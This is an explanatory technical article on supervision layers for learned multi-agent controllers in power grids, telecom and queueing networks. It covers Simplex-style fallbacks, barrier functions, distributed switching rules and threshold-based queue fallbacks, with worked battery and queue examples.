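# Supervision layers for multi-agent reinforcement learning in operational networks

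## What does a supervision layer do, and what does it mean for a network to be stable?

A supervision layer checks what automatic controllers are about to do to a network, and replaces, blocks or corrects any action that would take the network outside its limits. Each replacement, block or correction is called an *intervention*. The layer is separate from the controllers and works while the network runs. The controllers learned their behaviour by trial and error, not from an engineer's rules, and several of them act on the same network at once. Operational networks are networks in live use whose failure harms the people who rely on them, such as power grids, mobile networks and sets of traffic signals.

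Grid engineers turn to reinforcement learning partly because grids have become harder to model. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists voltage regulation, frequency control, demand response and energy storage among the tasks. It attributes the interest to renewable and small local generation, which adds uncertainty that an explicit model may not capture. It also lists obstacles to deployment, including safety limits, the large amount of experience needed for training, and rare but critical emergencies. Mistakes on a grid can also spread. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that an overloaded line, an out-of-bounds voltage or a disconnected part of the grid can set off cascading failures and large blackouts.

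Engineers have recognised power system stability as a problem since the 1920s (Kundur, Paserba and colleagues, 2004, *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability*), and researchers have discussed risk in reinforcement learning since at least the 1990s (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). *SMILE-IT*, a Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) project on multi-agent learning for networks, addressed both problems. Its central question was how complex networks can organise themselves and stay stable without losing performance. Its requirements included a guaranteed minimum level of performance at all times, even in unexpected situations.

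### Several controllers, one network

In reinforcement learning, a controller receives an observation at each time step (a price, say, and the charge left in a battery), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm keeps adjusting the rule that turns observations into actions, which the field calls a policy, so that the rewards add up to as much as possible. Formally, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

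$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. The policy that comes out of training is the *learned controller*.

The standard model for a single controller is the Markov decision process. The network has a state $s$, and the controller's action $a$ moves it to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they do not change over time. The usual guarantees that learning will settle on a good policy require both conditions.

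With several controllers, the setting becomes a *Markov game*. Each agent has its own actions and reward, but all agents share one state. The next state depends on the current state and the *joint action* $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, which combines the agents' simultaneous actions, through $T(s'\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$. The agents may all receive the same reward, or their rewards may differ or even conflict. In practice, each agent usually observes only its own part of the network.

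Suppose two batteries, A and B, feed the grid through one line rated at 6 megawatts (MW). Each can discharge anywhere between 0 and 5 MW and has its own learned controller, whose reward grows with what the battery earns. When the price rises, both controllers receive the same signal and each battery discharges 5 MW, so the line carries 10 MW. Their joint action overloads the line, but inspecting either controller alone would reveal no mistake, because 5 MW is below the rating and the price is high.

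If we plot A's output against B's on a square, the safe pairs are those with $a+b\le 6$, and the unsafe pairs fill a triangle in the far corner that covers 8 of the square's 25 units of area. An output of 1 MW or less is safe whatever the other battery does. When A's output is above 1 MW, safety also depends on B's output. Real lines take time to heat up and can carry a short overload, which this example ignores. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes the same problem in telecom networks, where control decisions that are acceptable individually can conflict through the resources and network state they share.

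The batteries also show why learning is harder in company. Suppose that A and B learn independently, each treating the other as part of the scenery, and that at high prices B discharges 5 MW with probability $p$ and otherwise sits idle. Early in training $p$ is 0.1, so A's full discharge overloads the line one time in ten. Then B's training picks up that high prices pay, and $p$ climbs to 0.9. The same action by A now overloads the line nine times in ten, though nobody has touched the line or battery A. What A faces is

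$$T_A(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b}T(s'\mid s,a,b)\,\pi_B(b\mid s)$$

and $\pi_B$ changes with every update that B makes. The field's name for this is *non-stationarity*. If A responds by holding back, B meets an emptier line, and the lesson for B changes too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists instability, oscillation and failure to converge among the possible results, while noting that independent learning does work in practice on simple cooperative tasks.

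*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes central training with local execution as the dominant approach for agents that cooperate. During training, often in a simulator, a component called a critic receives the full state and every agent's action, and scores them together. For the batteries, the critic would score the pair (5, 5) differently from (5, 1), and training could settle on A selling 5 MW at high prices and B selling 1 MW. In live use, the critic is no longer used, and each controller acts on its own observation without a message from the other.

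According to the guide, this arrangement resolves non-stationarity during training. That is right as far as the critic's input goes, because once the input includes all the actions, the network's response to them no longer shifts, even if the policies being evaluated still change. But nothing enforces the division after training. If the line's rating falls to 4 MW on a hot day and neither controller observes the rating, the two will keep sending 6 MW.

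### Four properties that go by the name of stability

People call a network stable when it stays within its limits, when it settles after a disturbance, when its queues do not grow without bound, and sometimes just when it works well. These are different properties, and a supervision layer that ensures one may not help with the others.

A network has to stay within its limits at every step, so a single breach is a failure, however good the average is. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls this an instantaneous constraint and illustrates it with voltage, which has to satisfy $V_{\min}\le V_t\le V_{\max}$ at each point of a grid. A *safe state* is one in which every such limit holds. The batteries have only one limit, the 6 MW on the line.

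Kundur and colleagues define power system stability as the ability, from a given starting condition, to regain an operating equilibrium after a physical disturbance, with most variables bounded so that practically the whole system stays intact. Frequency is the clearest example. When a large generator trips, as IEEE's *Power system stability* explains, the remaining generators slow down as they take up the deficit, and the frequency drops. Governors, the speed regulators on conventional generators, stop the drop within seconds, and a slower automatic control returns the frequency to its nominal value over minutes. A system can also lose voltage stability. If loads draw more reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage and does no net work) than the generators and compensating devices can supply, voltages fall until the system collapses.

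Stability in this sense is always relative to a disturbance. A grid in a given condition can be stable for one large disturbance and unstable for another. Kundur and colleagues consider it impractical and uneconomical to design for every possible disturbance, so planners pick those that are reasonably likely. A claim that learned controllers keep a grid stable therefore needs a list of the disturbances it covers. It also needs an up-to-date account of what can go wrong. *Definition and classification of power system stability*, which presents the results of a task force formed in 2016, extends the old definitions to grids full of fast power electronics.

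A power grid can settle after a disturbance but exceed its operating limits on the way. *Augmented Synchronization of Power Systems* (2021) counts a grid as having survived a large shock, such as a short circuit, if its frequencies settle near 50 or 60 Hz and its voltages settle within a safe region. *A Robustness Measure of Transient Stability under Operational Constraints in Power Systems* (2018) also requires the grid to stay within its operating limits throughout the recovery, and presents this as a departure from the classical test, which covers only where the grid ends up. Conversely, a grid whose voltages are all within bounds now may have just begun to collapse.

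Queues need a notion of their own, because a busy queue never comes to rest. Take a mobile base station that receives 100 packets per millisecond on average and can send 90 (the numbers are invented). Its backlog grows by about ten packets every millisecond, without end. If it can send 110, and arrivals do not vary too wildly, the backlog rises and falls but has a finite average. *Strong stability* is the requirement that this holds for every queue in the network:

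$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,[Q_k(t)]<\infty\qquad\text{for every queue }k$$

where $Q_k(t)$ is the length of queue $k$ at step $t$. Finite is a weak word here. An average backlog of a million packets passes the test, and so does a network with an occasional burst that would overflow a real buffer.

Good performance means high throughput and low delay, energy use and financial cost. It has no natural threshold, and these goals conflict. Belter and Głąbowski describe one telecom controller that uses more resources to increase throughput while another reduces the available resources to save energy. Each controller's behavior is reasonable locally, but service can still get worse. For supervision, performance matters mostly because it rules out layers that avoid failures by preventing useful work. For example, a layer that held both batteries at 0 MW forever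 would never let the line overload, but the batteries would serve no purpose.

### Limits in training and limits at run time

A designer can try to train a learned controller to respect limits, most simply by subtracting a penalty from the reward when it breaks them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two controllers share their earnings and pay a penalty of €500 for every hour in which the line carries more than 6 MW. Full discharge sells 4 MW more than that limit allows. At a price of €100 per megawatt-hour, the extra 4 MW earn €400 in an hour, which is less than the penalty, so the controllers do better to stay within the limit. At €200 they earn €800, and overloading the line becomes profitable. The penalty therefore fails in the hours when both batteries have most reason to discharge. Kushwaha and colleagues note more generally that combining reward and cost in one weighted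 sum requires tuning the weights and does not guarantee that the constraint holds.

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the limit apart from the reward. Each step now carries a cost $c_t$ as well, and the algorithm maximises $J(\pi)$ subject to

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Many algorithms solve this by adjusting the penalty automatically. They subtract $\lambda c_t$ from the reward, raise $\lambda$ while the measured $J_c$ exceeds $d$, and lower it when $J_c$ is below $d$. This is better than guessing €500, but the formula bounds only an expected total. Suppose the cost is 1 in any step in which the line overloads and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=1$. A pair of controllers that overloads the line in one step out of a hundred, or about three times a day with five-minute steps, has an expected discounted cost of $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$ and so satisfies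 the constraint.

Setting $d$ to zero turns the average into a hard limit in theory, because the cost is never negative and so an expected total of zero allows no breach. In practice, training only produces a policy that approximately met the constraint in the situations training included. Krasowski and colleagues therefore class such constraints as soft. The agent may try any action while it learns, and it usually becomes safer with experience, but it has no formal guarantee of safety. An advantage of soft methods is that they need no explicit model of the network.

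A supervision layer works on each action individually, at the moment it is taken. Kushwaha and colleagues find limits that must hold at every step significantly harder to handle than cumulative ones, and report that many algorithms leave them to an external mechanism of this kind. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* makes an especially strong claim for its own architecture, that hard limits hold regardless of the learned policy's quality or training data because a separate layer evaluates the actions. Enforcing the limits then depends on the layer, which needs a model of the network. For a hard guarantee, Krasowski and colleagues require that model to cover everything about the real system that affects safety, and to overestimate uncertainty rather than underestimate it. Their methods do not apply where no such model exists.

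Belter and Głąbowski stress that a decision may be acceptable when the layer evaluates it but unacceptable by the time it takes effect, because another controller has changed the network in between. For example, A's 5 MW output is harmless while B is idle but contributes to an overload once B discharges more than 1 MW.

### Three ways to act on an unsafe proposal

Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods for handling a proposal that fails the check into replacement, masking and projection. Each method gives a different result for the batteries' proposal of 5 MW apiece.

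When the learned controller might cause harm, the layer can hand control to a *fallback controller*, which is simple and trusted. The Simplex architecture, from safety-critical control, is built on this idea. A fallback for the batteries might switch both to idle. The line would then carry no power, and the owners would lose that hour's sales.

The layer can instead block actions in advance, so the controllers choose only from those that remain. A *shield* does this by removing or replacing actions according to a written safety rule. If A chooses first and takes 5 MW, B may choose anything from 0 to 1 MW. The line can run at its full 6 MW, but who earns the money depends on who chooses first.

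The remaining type of layer, called a *safety filter* here, corrects the proposal while changing it as little as possible. The safe pair nearest to (5, 5) by straight-line distance is (3, 3), so the filter reduces each battery's proposed power by 2 MW.

A supervision layer first needs a test of whether an action is safe. Krasowski and colleagues write this test as a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that equals 1 if the method can verify action $a$ in state $s$ as safe, and 0 otherwise. The test may reject some safe actions, but it must never pass an unsafe one. It also has to look beyond the next step, because a state can be within all its limits even when every available action would lead outside them.

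The framework is for a single agent and was tested on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, not on a network. It assumes that the full state is visible and that the transition probabilities do not change over time. When several agents are learning, these probabilities can stay fixed for the joint action, but they change from each agent's perspective while the others are still learning. The test also needs more than one agent's proposal. Separate layers on batteries A and B would each compare 5 MW with the 6 MW rating and let it through.

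## How does a layer hand control to a trusted fallback?

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a verified fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses between them at every control step. The unverified controller may be learned, though several of the experiments below used hand-written rules instead. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to restrict the learned controller's authority, so the controller itself never has to be verifiable and only the fallback and the decision module need proofs.

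In a control step, the unverified controller reads the state and proposes an action. The decision module works out where the system could be by the end of the step and checks whether the fallback could still keep it safe from there. If so, the module allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over and stays in control until the state is far enough from danger for the module to switch back.

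A voltage inside its band may be rising too fast for any controller to stop it in time. The decision module therefore uses the *recoverable set*, the safe states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. A better fallback has a larger recoverable set, so the learned controller can stay in control in more states. Because the set depends on the fallback, a switching rule does not carry over from one system to another, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design it for each use case.

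### Barrier functions

At run time, the decision module needs a quick way to tell how close the state is to the edge of the recoverable set. A *barrier function* $h(x)$ provides one. It is a number computed from the state $x$, positive inside the set and zero on its edge. An action keeps the system inside if it satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Deep inside the set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Closer to the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ may not fall at all. To leave the set, the state would have to pass through $h=0$ while $h$ was still decreasing, which the condition forbids. This is an application of Nagumo's theorem, a general result about when a system cannot leave a set. The proof also requires that the slope of $h$ does not vanish on the edge,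 because where $h$ is flat, its rate of change says nothing about which way the state is moving.

For the two batteries on the 6 MW line, let $L=a+b$ be the loading. The obvious barrier function is $h=6-L$, the unused capacity. If $\alpha(h)$ is $h$ per minute, the loading may rise by at most 2 MW per minute at 4 MW, by 0.5 MW per minute at 5.5 MW, and not at all at 6 MW.

Most systems have no such obvious $h$. Engineers often search for one with sum-of-squares optimisation, a numerical method that works on polynomials. If the system's equations are not polynomial, engineers have to rewrite or approximate them first. If they use an approximation, the proof covers the approximate system.

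### One switch for each agent

Classical Simplex has a single decision module, which would need every agent's state and proposal at every step if it supervised many agents. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead give each agent its own unverified controller, fallback and decision module. Each module reads only the states of its own agent and that agent's neighbours. The agents switch independently, so some can be in fallback while others are not.

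The difficulty is with limits that involve two agents. Their barrier condition is one inequality containing both actions, $u_i$ and $u_j$:

$$P_{ij}u_i+Q_{ij}u_j\le b_{ij}$$

A central controller could pick the two actions together. Two separate controllers, choosing at the same moment, cannot be sure of satisfying the inequality unless they negotiate first. Distributed Simplex avoids the negotiation by splitting the limit into halves:

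$$P_{ij}u_i\le \tfrac{1}{2}b_{ij},\qquad Q_{ij}u_j\le \tfrac{1}{2}b_{ij}$$

If each agent respects its own half, adding the two gives the original limit back.

Suppose the batteries' line carries 4 MW and $\alpha$ lets the loading use up all the remaining capacity in one step. The two may then add 2 MW between them, or 1 MW each after the split. A could add 2 MW just as safely if B added nothing, but the split rules this out because A has no guarantee of what B will do. Mehmood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in the journal version of the paper, acknowledge that halving can restrict the agents too much. However, it avoids several rounds of messages at every step.

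Only the fallbacks have to respect the halves. Among the actions that respect them, each fallback picks the one that raises its barrier functions fastest, giving most weight to the limit closest to a violation. It has no information about what its neighbours will do, so it ranks its own actions as if theirs were zero. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve fast enough to repeat at every step.

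### When to switch, and when to switch back

An agent's unverified controller can propose any action, so its decision module checks against the worst case. In the 2020 version, the module computes $\lambda$, the most $h$ could fall in one step, whatever actions the agents take. It switches to the fallback when $h<\lambda$. It switches back only when $h>m\lambda$, for some $m$ greater than 1, so that control does not switch back and forth at every step.

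Suppose each battery can change its output by at most 2 MW per step, and the fallback ramps both down towards idle. In the worst case both batteries ramp up and the total rises by 4 MW in one step, so $\lambda=4$. The fallback must take over once the loading exceeds 2 MW, a third of the line's capacity. If the module checks four times as often, with the same batteries and line, each battery can add only 0.5 MW per step. The total can then rise by at most 1 MW per step, so the threshold moves up to 5 MW.

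Step length matters even more for switching back. With the long steps and $m=2$, control returns only when $h>8$, but $h$ is only 6 when both batteries are idle, so the fallback would never return control. With the short steps, it returns control once the loading drops below 4 MW.

The test is this cautious partly because it ignores what the agent has proposed. In the 2021 conference version of the paper, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues changed the test for switching to the fallback so that it uses the agent's proposal and assumes worst-case behaviour only from its neighbours. If A proposes to keep its output constant, in the worst case B adds 2 MW. A can then stay under its learned controller up to a loading of 4 MW, even with long steps.

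### Why the whole system stays safe

Under the safety theorem, a system that starts in the recoverable set never leaves it if every agent runs this scheme. The proof is by induction over time steps and considers two neighbours whose joint state is recoverable. If at least one of them is under its unverified controller, that agent's test has already allowed for the worst the other could do, so the pair's barrier function is still positive at the end of the step. If both are in fallback, each stays within its half of the limit. In either case, the next state is also recoverable.

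The journal version states more openly than the first version that the fallback's optimisation must have a solution whenever the fallback is in control. This can fail when an agent has several neighbours and no single action satisfies its half of every constraint it shares with them. To avoid this, Mehmood and colleagues add a rule that switches to the fallback early if the range of permitted actions becomes too small, but the theorem still assumes that a solution exists.

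The other condition is that all agents update at the same moment. The 2020 paper describes this as a simplification that could be relaxed, but the journal version says that equal halves make it necessary. This condition is awkward for telecom networks because, as Belter and Głąbowski point out, a radio controller may act within milliseconds while an orchestration system (software that places services on machines) works over minutes or hours. They regard Simplex as a useful principle that does not transfer directly to such networks. The theorem also requires all agents to follow the same physical model, whereas a grid usually mixes batteries, solar inverters and generators.

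There is a gap in the switching test as well. The 2020 test multiplies the worst current rate of change by the length of the step, although that rate may itself change during the step. For the batteries the calculation is exact, because their ramp rates are fixed. The later versions predict $h$ with a Taylor approximation, a polynomial built from its present rates of change, but leave out the approximation's error. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, criticise this omission, although all four of them also worked on Distributed Simplex. For a single supervised controller, they close the gap by switching whenever

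$$\hat h(x,u)-\varepsilon(u)\le 0$$

where $\hat h(x,u)$ is the predicted value of $h$ after one step of action $u$, and $\varepsilon(u)$ is the largest error the prediction can have. They also switch if the state is so near its operating bounds that it could cross them within the step, because the error bound is valid only inside those bounds.

### Flocks and microgrids

Mehmood and colleagues first tried Distributed Simplex on 15 simulated robots that move as a flock and must stay at least 2 units apart. Each robot can brake at 5 units per second squared, so two robots closing at relative speed $\Delta v$ need a distance of $(\Delta v)^2/20$ to stop. Two robots meeting head-on at their top speed of 2.5 units per second need 1.25 units to stop, so they must be at least 3.25 units apart for the state to be recoverable, even though any distance above 2 counts as safe.

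Distributed Simplex supervised robots running the Reynolds flocking rules, a hand-written controller that moves each robot away from close neighbours, towards the middle of the group, and in the same direction as the others. Without Distributed Simplex, the robots broke the distance limit several times before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With it, from the same starting positions, they never broke the limit and settled after about 18 seconds. The robots spent an average of only 2.47% of the time in fallback, though this figure comes from one 50-second run with one starting arrangement. In a second test, four robots on deliberately conflicting routes also stayed clear of each other, again under a hand-written controller.

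The power-grid test simulated a microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. The model had six buses (connection points) and four inverters, the devices that connect sources such as solar panels and batteries to an alternating-current grid. The simulation covered two seconds of operation with the microgrid disconnected from the main grid. The voltages stayed within their limits but jumped when control switched. When the voltage at one node approached its upper limit, the fallback took over and pulled it down, which triggered the switch back.

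The jumps matter because a grid can satisfy every voltage limit and still not settle. If the main controller keeps pushing the voltage up and the fallback keeps pulling it down, the two could alternate indefinitely, and two seconds is too short to tell whether they will. The barrier condition does not penalise a sudden change that ends inside the set.

The experiment is weak evidence about multi-agent learning because the supervised controllers were hand-written here too, and only held the inverters' power settings at their nominal values. The limits were generous, from roughly 40% below the nominal voltage to 20% above it. Each limit concerned a single node, so the experiment did not test the split into halves. The barrier functions were found using a third-order approximation of the power-flow equations, so the proof does not strictly cover the original equations. The theorem also assumes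 that each agent's motion depends only on its own state and action, but the power an inverter injects depends on its neighbours' voltages. The simulation therefore supports the safety claim better than the theorem does in this case.

Damare and colleagues did supervise a learned controller, on a microgrid with a solar installation, a diesel generator and a battery. They ran it on an industry-standard real-time simulator. Only the solar inverter's controller was learned, so the experiment was not multi-agent. Its voltage limit was much tighter, at 3% either side of nominal. The researchers rewrote the fallback's equations as polynomials without approximation.

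The layer switches back to the learned controller after using the fallback because the learned controller performs better. With only the solar installation connected, alongside the main grid, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the fallback. The learned controller never triggered the switch to the fallback in the 100 ordinary runs of each configuration, so the switch was tested with an attack algorithm. The algorithm searched 100,000 starting states per configuration and found eight, six and five disturbed inputs that made the controller act dangerously. All of these inputs led to a voltage violation without the decision module, and none did with it.

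Damare and colleagues also measured how early the module switched to the fallback, using a dummy controller that steadily raised the voltage. On average over 100 runs, the module switched about three steps of 3.2 milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed the limit. A larger $m$ kept the fallback in control for longer after an attack; in the first configuration, the average was 7 steps with $m=2$ and 16 with $m=4$.

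The two microgrid studies together cover several agents with hand-written controllers and one agent with a learned controller, but neither puts several learned controllers on the same network.

### Checking a plan when nobody can verify the fallback

Proving that a fallback is safe can be hard. If the system and its limits are linear, a standard calculation produces both the fallback and the switching rule. For nonlinear systems no direct method exists, and some of the best candidates for a fallback, such as neural networks or controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step, are difficult to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) does not require this proof. Its fallback does not have to be correct, because the decision module checks the fallback's plans while the system runs.

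At each step, the unverified controller proposes an action. The fallback builds a plan, a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed action and ends somewhere the system can stay. The decision module simulates the whole plan on a model of the system. If every state is safe, and the system would stay safe if the last command were repeated forever, the module stores the plan and carries out its first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

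For the batteries, a plan might be to carry out both proposals and then ramp down to idle by up to 2 MW each per step. When the loading is 2 MW and both learned controllers propose to add 2 MW, the plan peaks at 6 MW, so the module accepts it. At 3 MW, the same proposals would take the line to 7 MW, so the module rejects the plan and the batteries follow the stored one, which ramps them down. At 4 MW, A may add 2 MW if B proposes to hold. The worst-case test would have put both batteries in fallback well before that point. Unlike that test, this module receives both proposals and decides for both batteries, so it has to be central.

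The system is safe because it starts with a stored safe plan and the module only ever replaces one safe plan with another. Every command it carries out therefore belongs to a safe plan, whatever the two controllers produce. A module that rejected everything would be safe too, so the paper also proves a property called transparency. Under this property, the unverified controller stays in control at every step if it only ever proposes actions from which some safe plan exists, the fallback always finds such a plan, and the module accepts every safe plan.

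The case studies involved robots and aircraft, not operational networks. In the largest, 15 simulated F-16s flew towards the centre of the same circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks designed to avoid one other aircraft. When these neural networks directed the F-16s without the module, the aircraft collided. With the module, they stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500 feet. In a four-aircraft case, the neural networks were safe without the module but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. With the module, the minimum separation was 1,600 feet because the aircraft could stay closer to their intended paths.

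Black-Box Simplex still relies on an accurate model, and its simulation has to finish in time. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft, with a new decision every two seconds. Each plan must also end in a safe state. A car can pull over and a drone can land, but a power grid has no obvious equivalent if people depend on the supply. Leaving two batteries idle is safe only if another source can carry the load.

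### When one switch forces another

Suppose A's fallback, instead of going idle, has to supply a hospital with 4 MW. This is safe only while B stays at or below 2 MW. B's fallback guarantees that limit but its learned controller does not, so when A switches to its fallback, B has to switch as well, even if B's own test has found nothing wrong.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) handles such dependencies with contracts. Each component's contract states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs as long as those assumptions hold. If one component guarantees what another assumes, an engineer can prove a property of the whole system from the contracts alone, and can derive each component's switching rule from its own contract. Without contracts, a central module would have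 to consider every combination of controllers, and 20 switches give more than a million combinations.

Their example is a simulated ground rover that must never run out of power. One component picks the next target and another steers. The first has a fallback that sends the rover back to the last charging station, and switches to it when the battery falls to the energy needed for:

- one more planning period
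- turning round
- retracing that period's path
- retracing the rest of the path from the station.

The last figure relies on a guarantee that the return trip uses no more energy than the outward trip, apart from a fixed allowance for errors. Only the steering component's backtracking controller guarantees this, so a direct signal makes the steering component switch to it at the same time. In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 of its 100 units of energy and reached the station with 0.07 left. The allowance for errors was zero, so a slightly wrong battery reading could have stranded the rover.

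Unlike Distributed Simplex, contracts allow components to update at different rates, which suits networks. The rover's target planner, for example, runs half as often as its steering. However, someone still has to write down the dependencies, and Belter and Głąbowski list how to represent them as an open problem for telecom networks.

Phan and colleagues also identify a general limit of Simplex. The decision module checks only one period ahead, so it can catch a violation that is about to happen. It cannot enforce a requirement that something happens eventually, because no single step breaks such a requirement. Adding a deadline helps, and they extend their method to a rover that must visit all its targets within a given time. Strong stability of a queue, however, has no deadline. A backlog can grow for an hour and still have a finite long-run average, so no particular step should trigger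 a one-step test to switch.

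## Can a fallback keep queues bounded while a controller learns on the live network?

No single action can violate strong stability, so Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024) switch controllers based on the backlog in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*. A learned controller runs the network while the total number of waiting packets is at or below a threshold, and a classical controller with a stability proof takes over when the total exceeds it. As in Simplex, control passes to a trusted fallback, but this layer does not check the learned controller's proposed actions.

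The fallback is meant to let the controller train on the live network. A simulator may not match the real network, and policies often overfit to the conditions they trained in. Live training avoids both problems, but the controller's mistakes then lengthen real queues.

### Why long queues defeat a neural network

Queueing models usually give each queue unlimited capacity, partly because this simplifies the mathematics and partly because real buffers are often very large. A neural network trained only on backlogs of up to 50 packets will probably make poor decisions at 500, because neural networks extrapolate poorly. The queues then grow, the state moves further from the training data, and the next decision is likely to be worse. Wigmore and colleagues call this the *extrapolation loop*. In a simulator, the trainer can break the loop by occasionally resetting the state. On a live network,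 a reset may be very disruptive or impossible.

### MaxWeight and Backpressure

The method assumes that engineers already know a strongly stable controller, which they do for many queueing networks. The standard one is MaxWeight, which *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* (2025) traces to 1990 work by Tassiulas and Ephremides.

MaxWeight suits a base station where interference lets only one user transmit at a time. At each step, it multiplies the number of packets each user has waiting by the number that user's link can carry at that moment, then activates the link with the largest product. A user with 10 waiting packets and a link that can carry 1 scores 10. A user with 4 waiting packets and a link that can carry 3 scores 12, so that user transmits first.

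Backpressure extends the idea to networks in which packets pass through several queues. In the version that Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks*, use, a non-empty queue $i$ has the weight

$$w_i=\mu_i\,(q_i-q_{\text{next}})$$

where $\mu_i$ is its service rate, $q_i$ its length, and $q_{\text{next}}$ the length of the queue its packets join next, or zero if they leave the network. Each server works on its queue with the largest weight. At equal service rates, a queue of 5 whose packets leave the network takes priority over a queue of 12 that feeds a queue of 9. This avoids pushing packets into parts of the network that are already congested.

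Both rules reduce the sum of the squared queue lengths about as fast as possible. Serving $y$ packets from a queue of length $q$ lowers $q^2$ by roughly $2qy$, so serving the link with the largest product of backlog and capacity gives the largest drop. Neither rule requires knowledge of packet arrival rates. In many models, both stabilise the queues whenever any controller could, a property called throughput optimality. But they do not minimise delay, and a learned controller may be able to reduce it further.

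*Markov Decision Processing Networks*, a 2025 paper that covers networks with memories for quantum entanglement, describes an exception in which MaxWeight starves one queue although another policy would keep all of them stable. A designer therefore needs a proof that MaxWeight is stable on the specific network.

### Choosing the threshold

Let $\bar q$ be the total backlog and $\bar q^*$ the threshold. The combined controller is

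$$\pi_I=\begin{cases}\pi_\theta & \text{if }\bar q\le \bar q^*\quad\text{(learned controller)}\\ \pi_0 & \text{if }\bar q>\bar q^*\quad\text{(fallback)}\end{cases}$$

Wigmore and colleagues set the threshold by first running the fallback alone and recording how a *Lyapunov function* changes from step to step. This function, $\Phi$, is a non-negative number that grows with the queues, such as the sum of their squared lengths. Even under a good controller, $\Phi$ may rise on average when backlogs are small, because there is little to serve, but it falls when they are large. They choose a threshold above which the average change stays below a small negative number, so each intervention tends to reduce the backlog.

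The fallback rarely produces very long queues, so estimates for them are noisy. Discarding the estimates for the largest 5% of backlogs and smoothing the rest lowered the threshold from 44 packets to 22 in a network with four users. Either threshold would preserve stability, but the learned controller has fewer states to learn with the lower one.

### Why a finite region is enough

A controller is strongly stable if there are a Lyapunov function $\Phi$, a finite set of states $S_1$ and a finite constant $B$ such that, in every state $s_t$,

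$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\mid s_t\big]\ \le\ -(1+\bar q_t)+B\cdot\mathbf 1[s_t\in S_1]$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 inside $S_1$ and 0 outside. Outside $S_1$, $\Phi$ must fall on average, and must fall faster the more packets are waiting. Inside, it may rise, but only by a limited amount. Adding the inequality over $T$ steps, and using the fact that $\Phi$ cannot drop below zero, gives

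$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}[\bar q_t]\ \le\ B-1+\frac{\Phi(s_0)}{T}$$

The last term vanishes as $T$ grows, so the long-run average backlog is finite, as strong stability requires.

Suppose the fallback meets this condition and a learned controller takes over in some finite region. Outside both that region and $S_1$, the fallback is still in control, so the inequality holds as before. Inside either one, the backlog and the number of packets that can arrive in one step are bounded, so $\Phi$ can rise only by a bounded amount, and the inequality holds with a larger $B$. This bound applies to every possible action, so the guarantee also holds while training keeps changing the policy.

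Consider an example with one queue and invented numbers. A packet arrives with probability 0.4 per step, and serving a nonempty queue removes a packet with probability 0.5. The learned controller idles whenever fewer than 20 packets are waiting. The fallback takes over at 20 and always serves. Under the fallback, the queue grows by one with probability $0.4\times0.5=0.2$ and shrinks by one with probability $0.6\times0.5=0.3$, so it shrinks by 0.1 packets per step on average.

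With $\Phi=10q^2$, the average change in $\Phi$ under the fallback is $5-2q$, which meets the condition for $q \ge 6$. The worst case under the learned controller is idling at 19 packets, where $\Phi$ rises by 156 on average. Setting $B=176$ covers this case, and the formula then bounds the average queue at 175 packets, whichever learned controller runs below the threshold.

The exact average queue length is 21.4. Once the queue reaches 19, it never gets shorter, because the learned controller stops serving it. If the queue were always served, the average would be 2.4. Dividing these averages by the arrival rate gives an average packet wait of 53.5 steps with the idle controller and 6 with constant service. Service is poor even though the fallback is in control 80% of the time. If the learned controller idled at every backlog up to 1,000, the average would be 1,002.4, and the queue would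 still be strongly stable. The layer guarantees that the queue stays bounded, but gives no useful guarantee about delay.

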